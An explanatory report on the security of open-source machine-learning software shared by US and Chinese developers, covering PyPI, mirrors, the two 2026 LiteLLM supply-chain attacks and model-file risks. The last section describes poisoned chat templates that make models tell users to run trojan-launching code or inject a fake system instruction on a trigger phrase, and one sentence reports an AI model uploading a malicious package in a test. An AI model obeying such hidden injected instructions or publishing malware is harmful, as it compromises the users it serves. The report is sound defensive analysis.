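# Securing the open-source machine-learning software that US and Chinese developers share

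## The software that American and Chinese AI developers share

Developers in the United States and China build artificial intelligence (AI) models with largely the same software. Engineers at Alibaba in Hangzhou and at Meta in California use the same library, PyTorch, install much of its supporting code from the same public repository, and can run finished models with the same programs. Most of this software is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code, and people in both countries write it. The main exception is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which is free but mostly closed source. A flaw in any of these programs affects developers in both countries, and so does a repair.

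Programmers rarely write a program from scratch. They use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. The packages a program needs in order to run are its dependencies, and these have dependencies of their own. For example, a developer can install vLLM, a program for running language models, with one command on an ordinary Linux machine. The installer also fetches PyTorch, which vLLM needs, then the Nvidia libraries that PyTorch needs, and so on, until the machine holds dozens of packages by people the developer doesn't know.

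Anyone may propose a change to an open-source package. Its maintainers decide which changes to accept and periodically publish a release, a numbered version packed into files that an installer can fetch. Most users install the release on trust, without ever reading the source code, which makes supply-chain attacks possible. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that a company will download, and so doesn't need to break into the company's computers. The attacker can alter the source code, the machine that packs the release, or the file in the package store.

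Engineers speak of the software behind a model as a stack, in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it.

| Layer | Shared software | Maker | Source code | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip software | CUDA | Nvidia | Mostly closed | CANN (Huawei) |
| Framework | PyTorch | Begun at Facebook, now in a foundation | Open | MindSpore (Huawei), PaddlePaddle (Baidu) |
| Package registry | Python Package Index | Python Software Foundation | Open | Copies of the same registry on Chinese servers |
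| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | Begun at the University of California, Berkeley | Open | DeepInfer (DeepSeek), FastDeploy (Baidu) |
| Model hub | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, a US company | Partly open | ModelScope (Alibaba) |

### Chips and CUDA

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do well because they perform thousands of small calculations at once. CUDA is a programming interface for Nvidia's chips, together with a collection of routines that Nvidia has tuned for them. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* points out that it works only on Nvidia's hardware. CUDA is free, and *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, treats this as a way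 of locking in demand for the chips. Even Amazon, Google and Meta, which design their own chips, still rely largely on PyTorch and CUDA.

Nvidia's position in China has weakened fast, though less in training than in sales. Of the about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped there in 2025, Nvidia supplied 55% and Chinese makers nearly 41%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that the Chinese share had passed half by July 2026, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

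In a November 2026 analysis for Unemployment Labs, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint...*, Will DePue searched the published weights of Chinese models for numerical traces of the hardware that created them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules restrict from export to China. Earlier models from the same four companies matched an older Nvidia generation. The trace shows which hardware produced the weights' starting values, so it makes training on Blackwell likely but does not prove it.

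Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which runs on its Ascend chips. MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China, described frequent random crashes and changes between versions that forced developers to rework their models. It added that DeepSeek had judged the Ascend 910C inadequate for training. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code, partly to recruit outside help. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which relays South China Morning Post reporting, cites one researcher's estimate that switching to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense.

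Yet by the end of 2026 some Chinese developers had trained large models on domestic chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained a model of 285 billion parameters entirely on 8,192 chips of the type that DeepSeek had rejected. It also reports that Meituan, a delivery company, completed a full training run on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators, and that ByteDance finished the first and longest phase of training for one model series on Chinese chips. A state newspaper has good reason to favour such stories, but independent reporting in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) also found a growing number of laboratories trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. So CANN and its domestic counterparts can now replace CUDA for some large training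 runs, though several of the best-known laboratories appear to prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### PyTorch and its Chinese rivals

Few developers write CUDA code directly. They describe a model in the programming language Python, using a framework, and Bruegel reports that most of them use PyTorch. The framework does two jobs that would otherwise take a programmer months. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error, which is needed for training, and it passes every calculation to a suitable routine for the machine's chip. On an Nvidia chip, those routines come from CUDA. Huawei publishes a plug-in, torch_npu, that supplies routines for its Ascend chips, so a laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can keep running standard PyTorch code.

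Chinese concern about relying on American machine-learning software dates back to at least 2019. That year, Hu and Soo's *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* described a Shanghai start-up that had chosen two American libraries, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, over Chinese ones. Some in the industry were then calling for a popular domestic framework in case they lost access to the American libraries. Baidu had released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei open-sourced MindSpore in 2020. By 2022 CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, was promoting both in its *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*.

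The available measures of how far Chinese frameworks have replaced PyTorch are crude and inconsistent. MERICS searched Gitee, a Chinese site for hosting source code, and got 684 results for MindSpore against more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, so this comparison should, if anything, overstate MindSpore's relative use. Chen's *The rise of China's AI framework* reports a claim that MindSpore had nearly 30% of China's framework market in 2024, under a headline attributing the claim to Huawei. Both figures could be right, because a search counts public projects, while a market share may include industrial customers who publish nothing. MERICS found MindSpore mostly in Huawei's own models, with some early use in industry. China Telecom's large model also ran on MindSpore from start to finish. MERICS found PaddlePaddle fairly widespread in Chinese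 industry, where one attraction is its ready-made models for common factory tasks. Baidu has since put new money into PaddlePaddle, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

Huawei's own conduct is perhaps better evidence than either number. Huawei owns MindSpore but also spends engineering time on making PyTorch work well on Ascend, which would be odd if Chinese developers were leaving PyTorch in large numbers. More than 250 organisations across China contribute to PyTorch and its sister projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), and the four companies in that title all belong to the foundation that houses PyTorch. There is also less reason than before to fear that China will be cut off from PyTorch. MERICS thinks the US government is unlikely to be able to keep the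 code from China, because PyTorch's licence is so permissive.

### Packages and serving engines

Developers use thousands of smaller Python packages alongside PyTorch. For example, Transformers, from Hugging Face, loads and runs published models, Safetensors provides a file format for model weights, and Ray spreads work over many machines. Developers get such packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a package registry, which is a public store from which their tools download software automatically. Tsinghua University, Alibaba Cloud and others run mirrors of PyPI, which are copies that update from the original. Many Chinese developers therefore install the same files from a nearer server, which makes downloads faster. But a mirror isn't a separate source of packages, and it can copy a tampered release from PyPI.

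Most of the source code for these packages is on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers propose and discuss changes. Chinese developers made up about 9% of its users in 2024, MERICS reports, and many of them prefer it to the Chinese site Gitee because it puts them in touch with colleagues abroad.

A serving engine is the software that runs a trained model for users. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and for each new fragment it needs intermediate results from all the earlier ones. These results quickly fill the chip's memory. The engine vLLM, which researchers at Berkeley released in June 2023, uses a technique from operating systems to manage this memory. It divides the stored results into small blocks and allocates memory one block at a time as each answer grows. SGLang, also from Berkeley, followed about half a year later. It keeps stored results after a request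 ends and reuses them when another request begins with the same text, such as when a company puts the same instructions before every customer's question.

Both engines began in California and now depend heavily on contributors in China. *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group's open-source office, Ant Open Source, estimates that roughly 33% of vLLM's contributors and about 52% of SGLang's are in China. These figures don't measure how much each person wrote or who has the final say on changes, and the same account describes the American company Red Hat as part of vLLM's backbone. They do show that engineers in China help develop the engines as well as use them. Tencent hosted a vLLM developers' meeting in Beijing at its headquarters in August 2025, with speakers from Huawei, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, according to PyTorch's *vLLM Beijing Meetup*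 (2025).

Chi and Xu report that Huawei has also contributed a mechanism to vLLM that lets different makers' chips plug into the engine. Like torch_npu, this allows the hardware to change while the shared software above it stays in place. DeepSeek has moved further from the shared software by writing its own engine for Ascend chips, DeepInfer, which it uses for its own service and published on 1 December 2026. That code is also open, but it is of little use without Huawei's hardware.

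### Models and the hubs that carry them

The last layer is the models themselves. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The main place to find them is Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a site that hosts model files and datasets. It had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, according to its report *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). At this layer, the rest of the world depends on China more than China depends on it. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads in the year before the report, more than those of any other country.

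*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower set of about 1,500 prominent language models. By March 2026, developers had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Many users also adapt models by training them further on their own data, and 70% of the new adaptations in February 2026 started from a Chinese model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, also ranks Qwen as the largest family on the site.

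Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Automated tests inflate them by repeatedly fetching the same small model, while a company that downloads a model once and then serves millions of customers adds only one to the count. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but say that other measures move in the same direction. They cite OpenRouter, a service through which developers rent access to many models, where Chinese models produced 72.7% of the text from the leading open models in January 2026. These worldwide figures do not separate out users in the United States, which makes American reliance harder to judge.

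The evidence for the United States consists mostly of individual cases. The Decoder, summarising a Stanford analysis, reported that US companies were increasingly adopting Chinese models. The vLLM team describes how DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, uses vLLM to run DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models for its customers. DigitalOcean's service was the fastest of the 12 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured on Qwen 3.5. Its American customers can therefore use a Chinese model on an engine that began in Berkeley and that engineers in Beijing and Shanghai help to write.

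China has banned Hugging Face, MERICS reports, a barrier that PyTorch and vLLM do not face there. Alibaba runs a similar hub, ModelScope, for the domestic market. Chinese laboratories still publish on Hugging Face to reach users elsewhere, and Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ModelScope has probably gone further than MindSpore in replacing its American counterpart for users inside China, though the ban is part of the reason. The two hubs often host the same files, so a dangerous file can still reach users of both.

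Engineers from rival companies in the US and China read, change and repair much of the same code, even though their governments restrict trade in the chips it runs on. A Huawei engineer who fixes a flaw in vLLM also protects DigitalOcean's customers, intentionally or not. Do the two rivals already work together to protect this software, or does each look after only itself and happen to benefit the other?

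## How shared packages are tampered with and how they are protected

Developers often install packages on machines that hold passwords and access keys, so an attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package can steal from thousands of organisations at once.

AI software gives attackers more openings than most software because it has so many dependencies. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers, against 14 for requests, a package that many Python programs use to fetch data from the web. The counts seem to include packages that only a library's own developers need, so an ordinary user probably installs fewer. Still, Gao and colleagues also compared the packages of 50 popular machine-learning projects with those of 50 popular Linux projects, and no Linux package had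 more than 150 dependencies. AI developers don't take more care in return, judging by public discussions on GitHub. Supply-chain security came up about as often as in other projects, and the makers of frameworks such as PyTorch lagged behind the people who build applications on them.

### Ways into a trusted package

The easiest attack is to publish a package whose name resembles a real one and wait for developers to install it by mistake. This requires no access to the real project, because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI. Three packages that posed as toolkits for Alibaba's AI services and hid malicious code in model files were downloaded almost 1,600 times before PyPI removed them, according to SC Media's *Malicious PyPI packages exploit ML models to deploy infostealer*. The fake package can also be a working copy of the real one. *Uncovering Similar but Different Packages in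 PyPI and Potential Security Threats* (Park, Han and Woo, 2026) found many packages that duplicate most of an existing package's code, and warns that this makes new malicious packages easier to create. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that one of its AI models had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a cybersecurity test.

An attacker used a variant of the name trick against PyTorch in December 2022. PyTorch's maintainers publish experimental "nightly" builds on their own server, which also hosted torchtriton, a package those builds needed. The attacker registered the unclaimed name torchtriton on PyPI, and the installer used the PyPI package instead of the one on PyTorch's server. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly build for Linux received the attacker's package, whose code could copy sensitive data from their machines. The maintainers then renamed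 the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases, which most people use.

A lookalike package works only if a person or an installer picks it by mistake. An attacker who steals the credentials for publishing a popular package doesn't need that mistake, because users will fetch the malicious release as a routine update. Projects often publish with a token, a long string that lets a program upload files without a person logging in. PyPI's *Incident Report* describes a cycle in which malware on one developer's machine collects tokens, the attackers use them to publish more malicious releases, and those releases collect more tokens.

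Attackers can also take over the build system. Large projects usually produce their releases with a pipeline, a series of automated steps that fetches the source code, tests it, packages it and uploads the result. An attacker who controls the pipeline can add code to the release without changing the public source, so reviewing the source will not reveal the attack.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers call more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that passes requests from their other software to the model providers. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, explains that the gateway stores the company's access keys for all of those providers, so one breached server can expose every key. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments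 in its data (*Three’s a Crowd*, 2026).

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's pipeline ran to look for security flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that made this possible. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets it didn't need. Those secrets included permanent credentials for PyPI. The pipeline also used whatever version of Trivy was current, rather than one the developers had checked.

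On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The code on GitHub remained clean. The malware gathered passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from each machine and sent them to a server unrelated to LiteLLM. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that investigators later linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members.

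The two versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for 2 hours 32 minutes according to PyPI. By PyPI's account, the first report of malware came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and its staff blocked the release 1 hour 12 minutes later (the parts add up to a minute less than the total, presumably from rounding). PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions during that time.

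These figures allow an estimate of how many installations went wrong:

- Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this is roughly 1,500 to 2,000 installs a minute, and PyPI uses 1,700.
- The bad versions were up for 152 minutes. At 1,700 a minute, users made about 258,000 installs of LiteLLM in that time.
- 119,000 divided by 258,000 is about 46%.

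With the lower and upper weekly figures, the share is 53% and 39%. So about half of all installs were of the newest version and delivered malware, while the rest were of a particular older version and were safe. The estimate assumes average traffic, but the attack happened on a Tuesday, when companies' automated systems are probably busier than at weekends. If so, the true share was lower. The same arithmetic favours PyPI's account of the timing, because 40 minutes at the usual rate would have produced only about 68,000 installs of any version, far fewer than the 119,000 downloads of the malicious ones.

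The number of victims may be lower or higher than the number of downloads. Many companies test their software on temporary machines that start empty and download every package again for each test, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. PyTorchKR adds that mirrors and build caches also fetch copies that perhaps nobody runs. On the other hand, a single copy in a company's cache may supply hundreds of its machines. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) suggested that "hundreds of thousands of systems" may have downloaded the packages, which is more than the number of downloads PyPI counted. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run, were unaffected because its developers had fixed the version of each package inside it.

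### What each protection proves

**Waiting periods.** PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases newer than a chosen age, such as three days. Three days is about 28 times as long as the March versions were available. An installer with this setting would have skipped both and chosen 1.82.6, which was clean. If every user had turned it on, only mirrors, scanners and others that copy new files on purpose would have downloaded the March versions. The installer uv already offered the setting in March, and pip, the standard installer, was due to add it in April.

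A waiting period protects users from malware only if somebody else finds it first. In March, PyPI learned of the problem through 13 reports from concerned users. If everybody waited, fewer users would encounter malware and report it, though security companies would probably fill much of the gap because they scan new releases. Waiting also won't stop malware that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period, as the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils did for weeks in 2024. It delays fixes too, so two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

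**Quarantine.** PyPI can block installation of a suspect release while its staff examine it. Because PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, it depends heavily on reports from outside researchers, and it now blocks a release automatically after enough reports from those it trusts. It automatically blocked a malicious release of telnyx, another package hit by the same campaign, but only after the release had been up for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's. Automation therefore does not help much until the reports arrive. Quarantine also does not affect copies already downloaded from PyPI.

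**Hashes and lock files.** A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package that a program needs, and the installer rejects anything else. This check confirms that the file being installed is identical to the one the developer locked. It protects well against malicious releases published after the lock file was created, but not if a malicious release was the newest version when the developer created it. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2026), warns that a locked malicious package can remain active even after PyPI removes it. PyPI also cautions that pip freeze, a command many developers use to create lock files, records version numbers but no hashes.

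**Signing.** A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key or account approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to confirm where a release came from even if thieves obtained the project's upload credentials again. This works as long as users check the signature and the thieves don't also control whatever makes it. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* shows a successful check of a recent image, which reports that the signature's contents are valid, a public log contains a record of it, and the signer's certificate is genuine. These checks verify the signer but don't examine what the code does.

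With **trusted publishing**, a project keeps no permanent upload token. For each release, the service that runs the project's pipeline confirms the pipeline's identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived credential. If LiteLLM had used this method in March, there would have been no long-lived PyPI token for the compromised scanner to steal. The method proves that a file came from the registered pipeline, but not who controlled the pipeline. About 45,000 projects had adopted it by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*. PyPI gains that many new projects in about two months, so stored tokens must still be common.

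PyPI lists four services that support trusted publishing: GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. The Chinese site Gitee isn't one of them, so Chinese projects that make their releases there have to either keep a stored token or move their releases to a foreign service.

A **provenance attestation** is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a file. Its main use is to expose releases that bypassed the normal release process. If LiteLLM had been attaching attestations before March, the two malicious versions that attackers uploaded with stolen credentials would have lacked them, and a user or an automated tool could have noticed. But a malicious file can still have an accurate attestation, because the attestation records how the file was produced, not whether it is safe.

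**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the public source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. A match shows that the build pipeline added nothing, though the source itself may still contain malicious code. The check also depends on someone taking the time to rebuild the package. Many projects' builds aren't reproducible yet because small differences, such as timestamps or compiler versions, change the resulting file.

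### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack on LiteLLM, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* described a new pipeline with isolated steps, a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing and container image labels that nobody could later move to a different image. LiteLLM's developers had also hired outside experts to review the code. Despite these measures, a second attack succeeded seven months after the first.

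On 27 May, LiteLLM's staff accidentally put the master key of an internal tool for running AI agents into a public GitHub repository. They quickly noticed, removed the file and noted that they needed to revoke the key, but Jensen and Wang (2026) admit in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the staff never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, found a GitHub token with full owner rights over all of LiteLLM's repositories, and used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens.

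On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its source code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The release repository's approval rules blocked the change at first, but the attacker overrode them with the owner's token. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office must approve it. Earlier that week, however, the staff had relaxed this rule so that they could publish more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. The attacker held the tokens to act as both engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway.

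| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| First weakness | Compromised scanner in the pipeline | Exposed key that nobody revoked |
| How the release reached PyPI | Direct upload with stolen credentials | Through LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time until first outside report | 1 h 19 min | 27 min |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 44 min |
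| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious |

The release passed the checks LiteLLM had added to establish where its software came from, because the project's own pipeline had, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" it. The pipeline had signed the container image in the usual way, so the signature was valid. Trusted publishing also worked as designed, since the upload came from the registered pipeline. An attestation that named only the release workflow would have looked normal, but one that also recorded where the workflow had fetched the source might have exposed the lookalike repository, if anyone had noticed the extra hyphen in its name.

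The measures that would have helped don't depend on the project's own pipeline. Users would have received the earlier, clean version if they had a lock file from the day before or waited three days before installing new releases. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malicious files appeared nowhere in the public source, so comparing the release with that source would also have revealed the attack. But such comparisons are hard to automate at present. Singh found that the release differed from the closest public version in five edited files, but four of those edits were harmless and also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases, so an alarm for every mismatch would have gone off for genuine releases too.

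The malicious version had fewer downloads this time, even allowing for the shorter period it was available. If LiteLLM was still getting about 1,700 installs a minute, there were some 177,000 installs while the October release was up. The 49,000 malicious downloads would be about 28% of that, compared with 46% in March. More users may have started to lock versions or delay updates, but the comparison is uncertain because the October install rate could have been quite different. The download count is again a poor measure of harm. Martin wrote that the attack was "believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", which seems to treat each download as a user. There were certainly some victims, since the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, but as of late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

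LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack, and in November it switched to a signing method that needs no stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal. This change would not have stopped the October attacker, who did not need the key because the pipeline was signing on request.

### How far a fix reaches

PyPI treats users in China and the United States alike. When its staff quarantined LiteLLM version 1.107.0 at 13:23 UTC, users in both countries could no longer install it directly from PyPI. LiteLLM's next clean release was also available to everyone. Neither step required any agreement or contact between Americans and Chinese.

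As part of a programme it runs with OpenAI, the American security company Trail of Bits recently searched LiteLLM's code for flaws. LiteLLM plans to put most of the resulting fixes straight into public releases, so OpenAI is helping to protect any Chinese competitor that uses LiteLLM.

But the benefits don't always reach both countries at the same time. The October release went up at 4:39 in the morning in Seattle and 19:39 in Hangzhou, when a Chinese developer was much more likely to be working. Automated systems install packages at all hours, which narrows the difference. The hour also slowed the response. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), but LiteLLM's staff found out only shortly before 13:00 UTC, which is 6 a.m. in California. They didn't remove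 the last container images until 14:20 UTC, partly because they had to wake the colleagues with access. A maintainer in China with the power to withdraw a release could have acted sooner, but each additional person with that power is another whose credentials an attacker can steal.

LiteLLM also now releases fixes for its most severe flaws first to organisations with access to a private package store, and later to the public. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that attackers with AI agents can turn a published fix into a working attack before most users have updated. PyTorchKR describes the store as being for enterprise customers, so early access depends on paying rather than on nationality. Even so, a Hangzhou start-up on the free version will stay exposed for longer than an enterprise customer in Seattle.

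Many developers in China install packages from mirrors. A repaired release normally reaches a mirror after a short delay, but mirrors remove deleted packages less reliably. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found malicious packages on mirrors in several countries, most noticeably in China. It traced part of the problem to mirroring software, including a program called Bandersnatch, that can leave a file on the mirror after PyPI has deleted the original.

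*IntelliRadar* (2024) checked five Chinese mirrors for malicious packages in the first half of 2024. Of the malicious packages that its scanning system identified, 781 were on Tsinghua's mirror, 168 on Tencent's, 53 on Douban's, 9 on Beijing Foreign Studies University's and 1 on Alibaba Cloud's. Tsinghua, Tencent and Douban confirmed the findings. Malware left on mirrors is common enough to be useful to researchers. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 12 PyPI mirrors for malware that PyPI itself no longer held.

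Some Chinese mirrors did not remove malicious packages promptly in 2024. Alibaba Cloud's mirror had only one such package, which suggests that the delays depended on how each operator ran its mirror, and that a large Chinese mirror could be kept nearly clean. Most of the malicious packages left on mirrors also pose only a modest danger. Many malicious packages are obscure lookalikes that do harm only if someone requests them by name, although users downloaded one of them more than 600 times from mirrors.

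A leftover version of a popular package would be much worse. LiteLLM published no clean successor to the March versions until 30 March, six days after the attack. Until then, a mirror that had copied 1.82.8 and missed its removal would have offered it as the newest version to anyone who asked for LiteLLM. The mirror studies predate the attack, so they don't show whether this happened. A slow mirror might have been safer than a fast one, because a mirror that copied PyPI once a day had only about a one in ten chance of doing so during the 2 hours 32 minutes in question.

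Waiting periods may also work less well through mirrors. To apply one, an installer has to know when each file was uploaded, and PyPI publishes these times in the newer, JSON-based version of its package index. According to *Cloudflare's New PyPI Mirror Service*, an undated blog post, Tsinghua's was the only main Chinese mirror to offer that version. If that is still true, developers who use the other mirrors may be unable to use waiting periods, which would have protected them from both LiteLLM attacks.

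The removal problem would be fairly easy to fix. *IntelliRadar* notes that mirrors receive no formal notice when PyPI removes a malicious package. PyPI could publish a list of removals for every mirror to check each time it copies new files, and mirror operators in China would only have to adjust their software to use it.

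## Model hubs and Nvidia's libraries: shared layers that one company controls

Hugging Face controls its model hub, and Nvidia controls its CUDA libraries. Each company decides what to scan, which flaws to fix first and what to tell the public. Users in the United States and China have to trust most of those decisions because they have much less information than they do about PyTorch, where anyone can read a release's source code and follow the maintainers' arguments about a change.

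Both layers may soon belong to the same company. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for the hub. Some reports give $11.9 billion because they leave out $1 billion in equity meant to retain staff (TechRadar, *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*). Regulators still have to approve the purchase, which is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). Huang promised that the hub would keep supporting models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep Chinese models on the site. In its filing on the deal, it noted that many important open models come from China and listed new government restrictions on such models as a risk.

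### How a model can carry code

A model's weights are only numbers, but the files that accompany them can contain programs, and so can some of the formats that store the weights. The oldest problem is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of these instructions can make Python look up any function by name and call it. An attacker can write a model file that runs a system command as soon as someone loads it. PyTorch saved weights this way for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it rebuilds only a short list of harmless types by default, but users can turn this restriction off, and older versions remain in use.

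Some repositories also include Python scripts. The Transformers library may not support a new model's design yet, so the model's makers supply the missing code. Transformers runs that code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code, which many people do because they are following the model's instructions.

An attacker can also ask the user to run a script. In May 2026 someone copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release, Privacy Filter, into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added a loading script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) showed that the script fetched password-stealing malware for Windows. Before Hugging Face removed it, the repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The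 attackers had probably inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy, so they could have infected far fewer people than the download count suggests.

Nearly every chat model also comes with a chat template, a small program written in a language called Jinja2. A language model takes one continuous text as input, so the template merges the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the output of any tools into the layout the model learned in training. Elliott (2026), in *The Program You Never Read*, points out that the template runs for every prompt, yet people who carefully scan a model's weights almost never look at it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that C++ programs for running models execute templates in a restricted environment with no access to the operating system. But a template can still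 add instructions that never appear in the chat window, and the model may follow them.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor, or table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. To load the file, a program only copies numbers into memory, so there are no instructions to execute. The loader also rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, which prevents an attacker from attaching a program to the end.

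| Where an attacker can hide something | What sets it off | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | Loading the file | Yes |
| A program after the last tensor | A separate command that extracts and runs it | Yes |
| A script in the repository | The user runs it or permits it to run | No |
| The chat template | Any prompt, or one with a trigger phrase | No |
| The weights themselves | A separate program, or ordinary use of the model | No |

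The last row covers two dangers. In a 2021 experiment called EvilModel, researchers hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. A safetensors loader would accept those weights as normal, but another program would still have to extract and run the malware. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code in certain situations. That model's file would contain no hidden program and would look normal.

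### The scan of November 2026

Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, metadata and chat template into one file. Programs that load a GGUF file read only the parts its header points to and ignore anything after them. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for poisoned templates and for data hidden at the end of GGUF files. The scanner examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, containing 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. A GGUF header shows where the weights end, so a scanner probably needs to fetch only the beginning and end of each file, which would explain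 how one researcher could cover so much data.

The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts. One account, Mir2k, had uploaded two models with a Windows trojan placed after the last tensor. The templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November, but on 26 November Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a particular line of code. Pasting that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan let an attacker control the computer remotely, read saved browser passwords, log keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

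The other account, timdedid, targeted people who let AI agents run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", timdedid's template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

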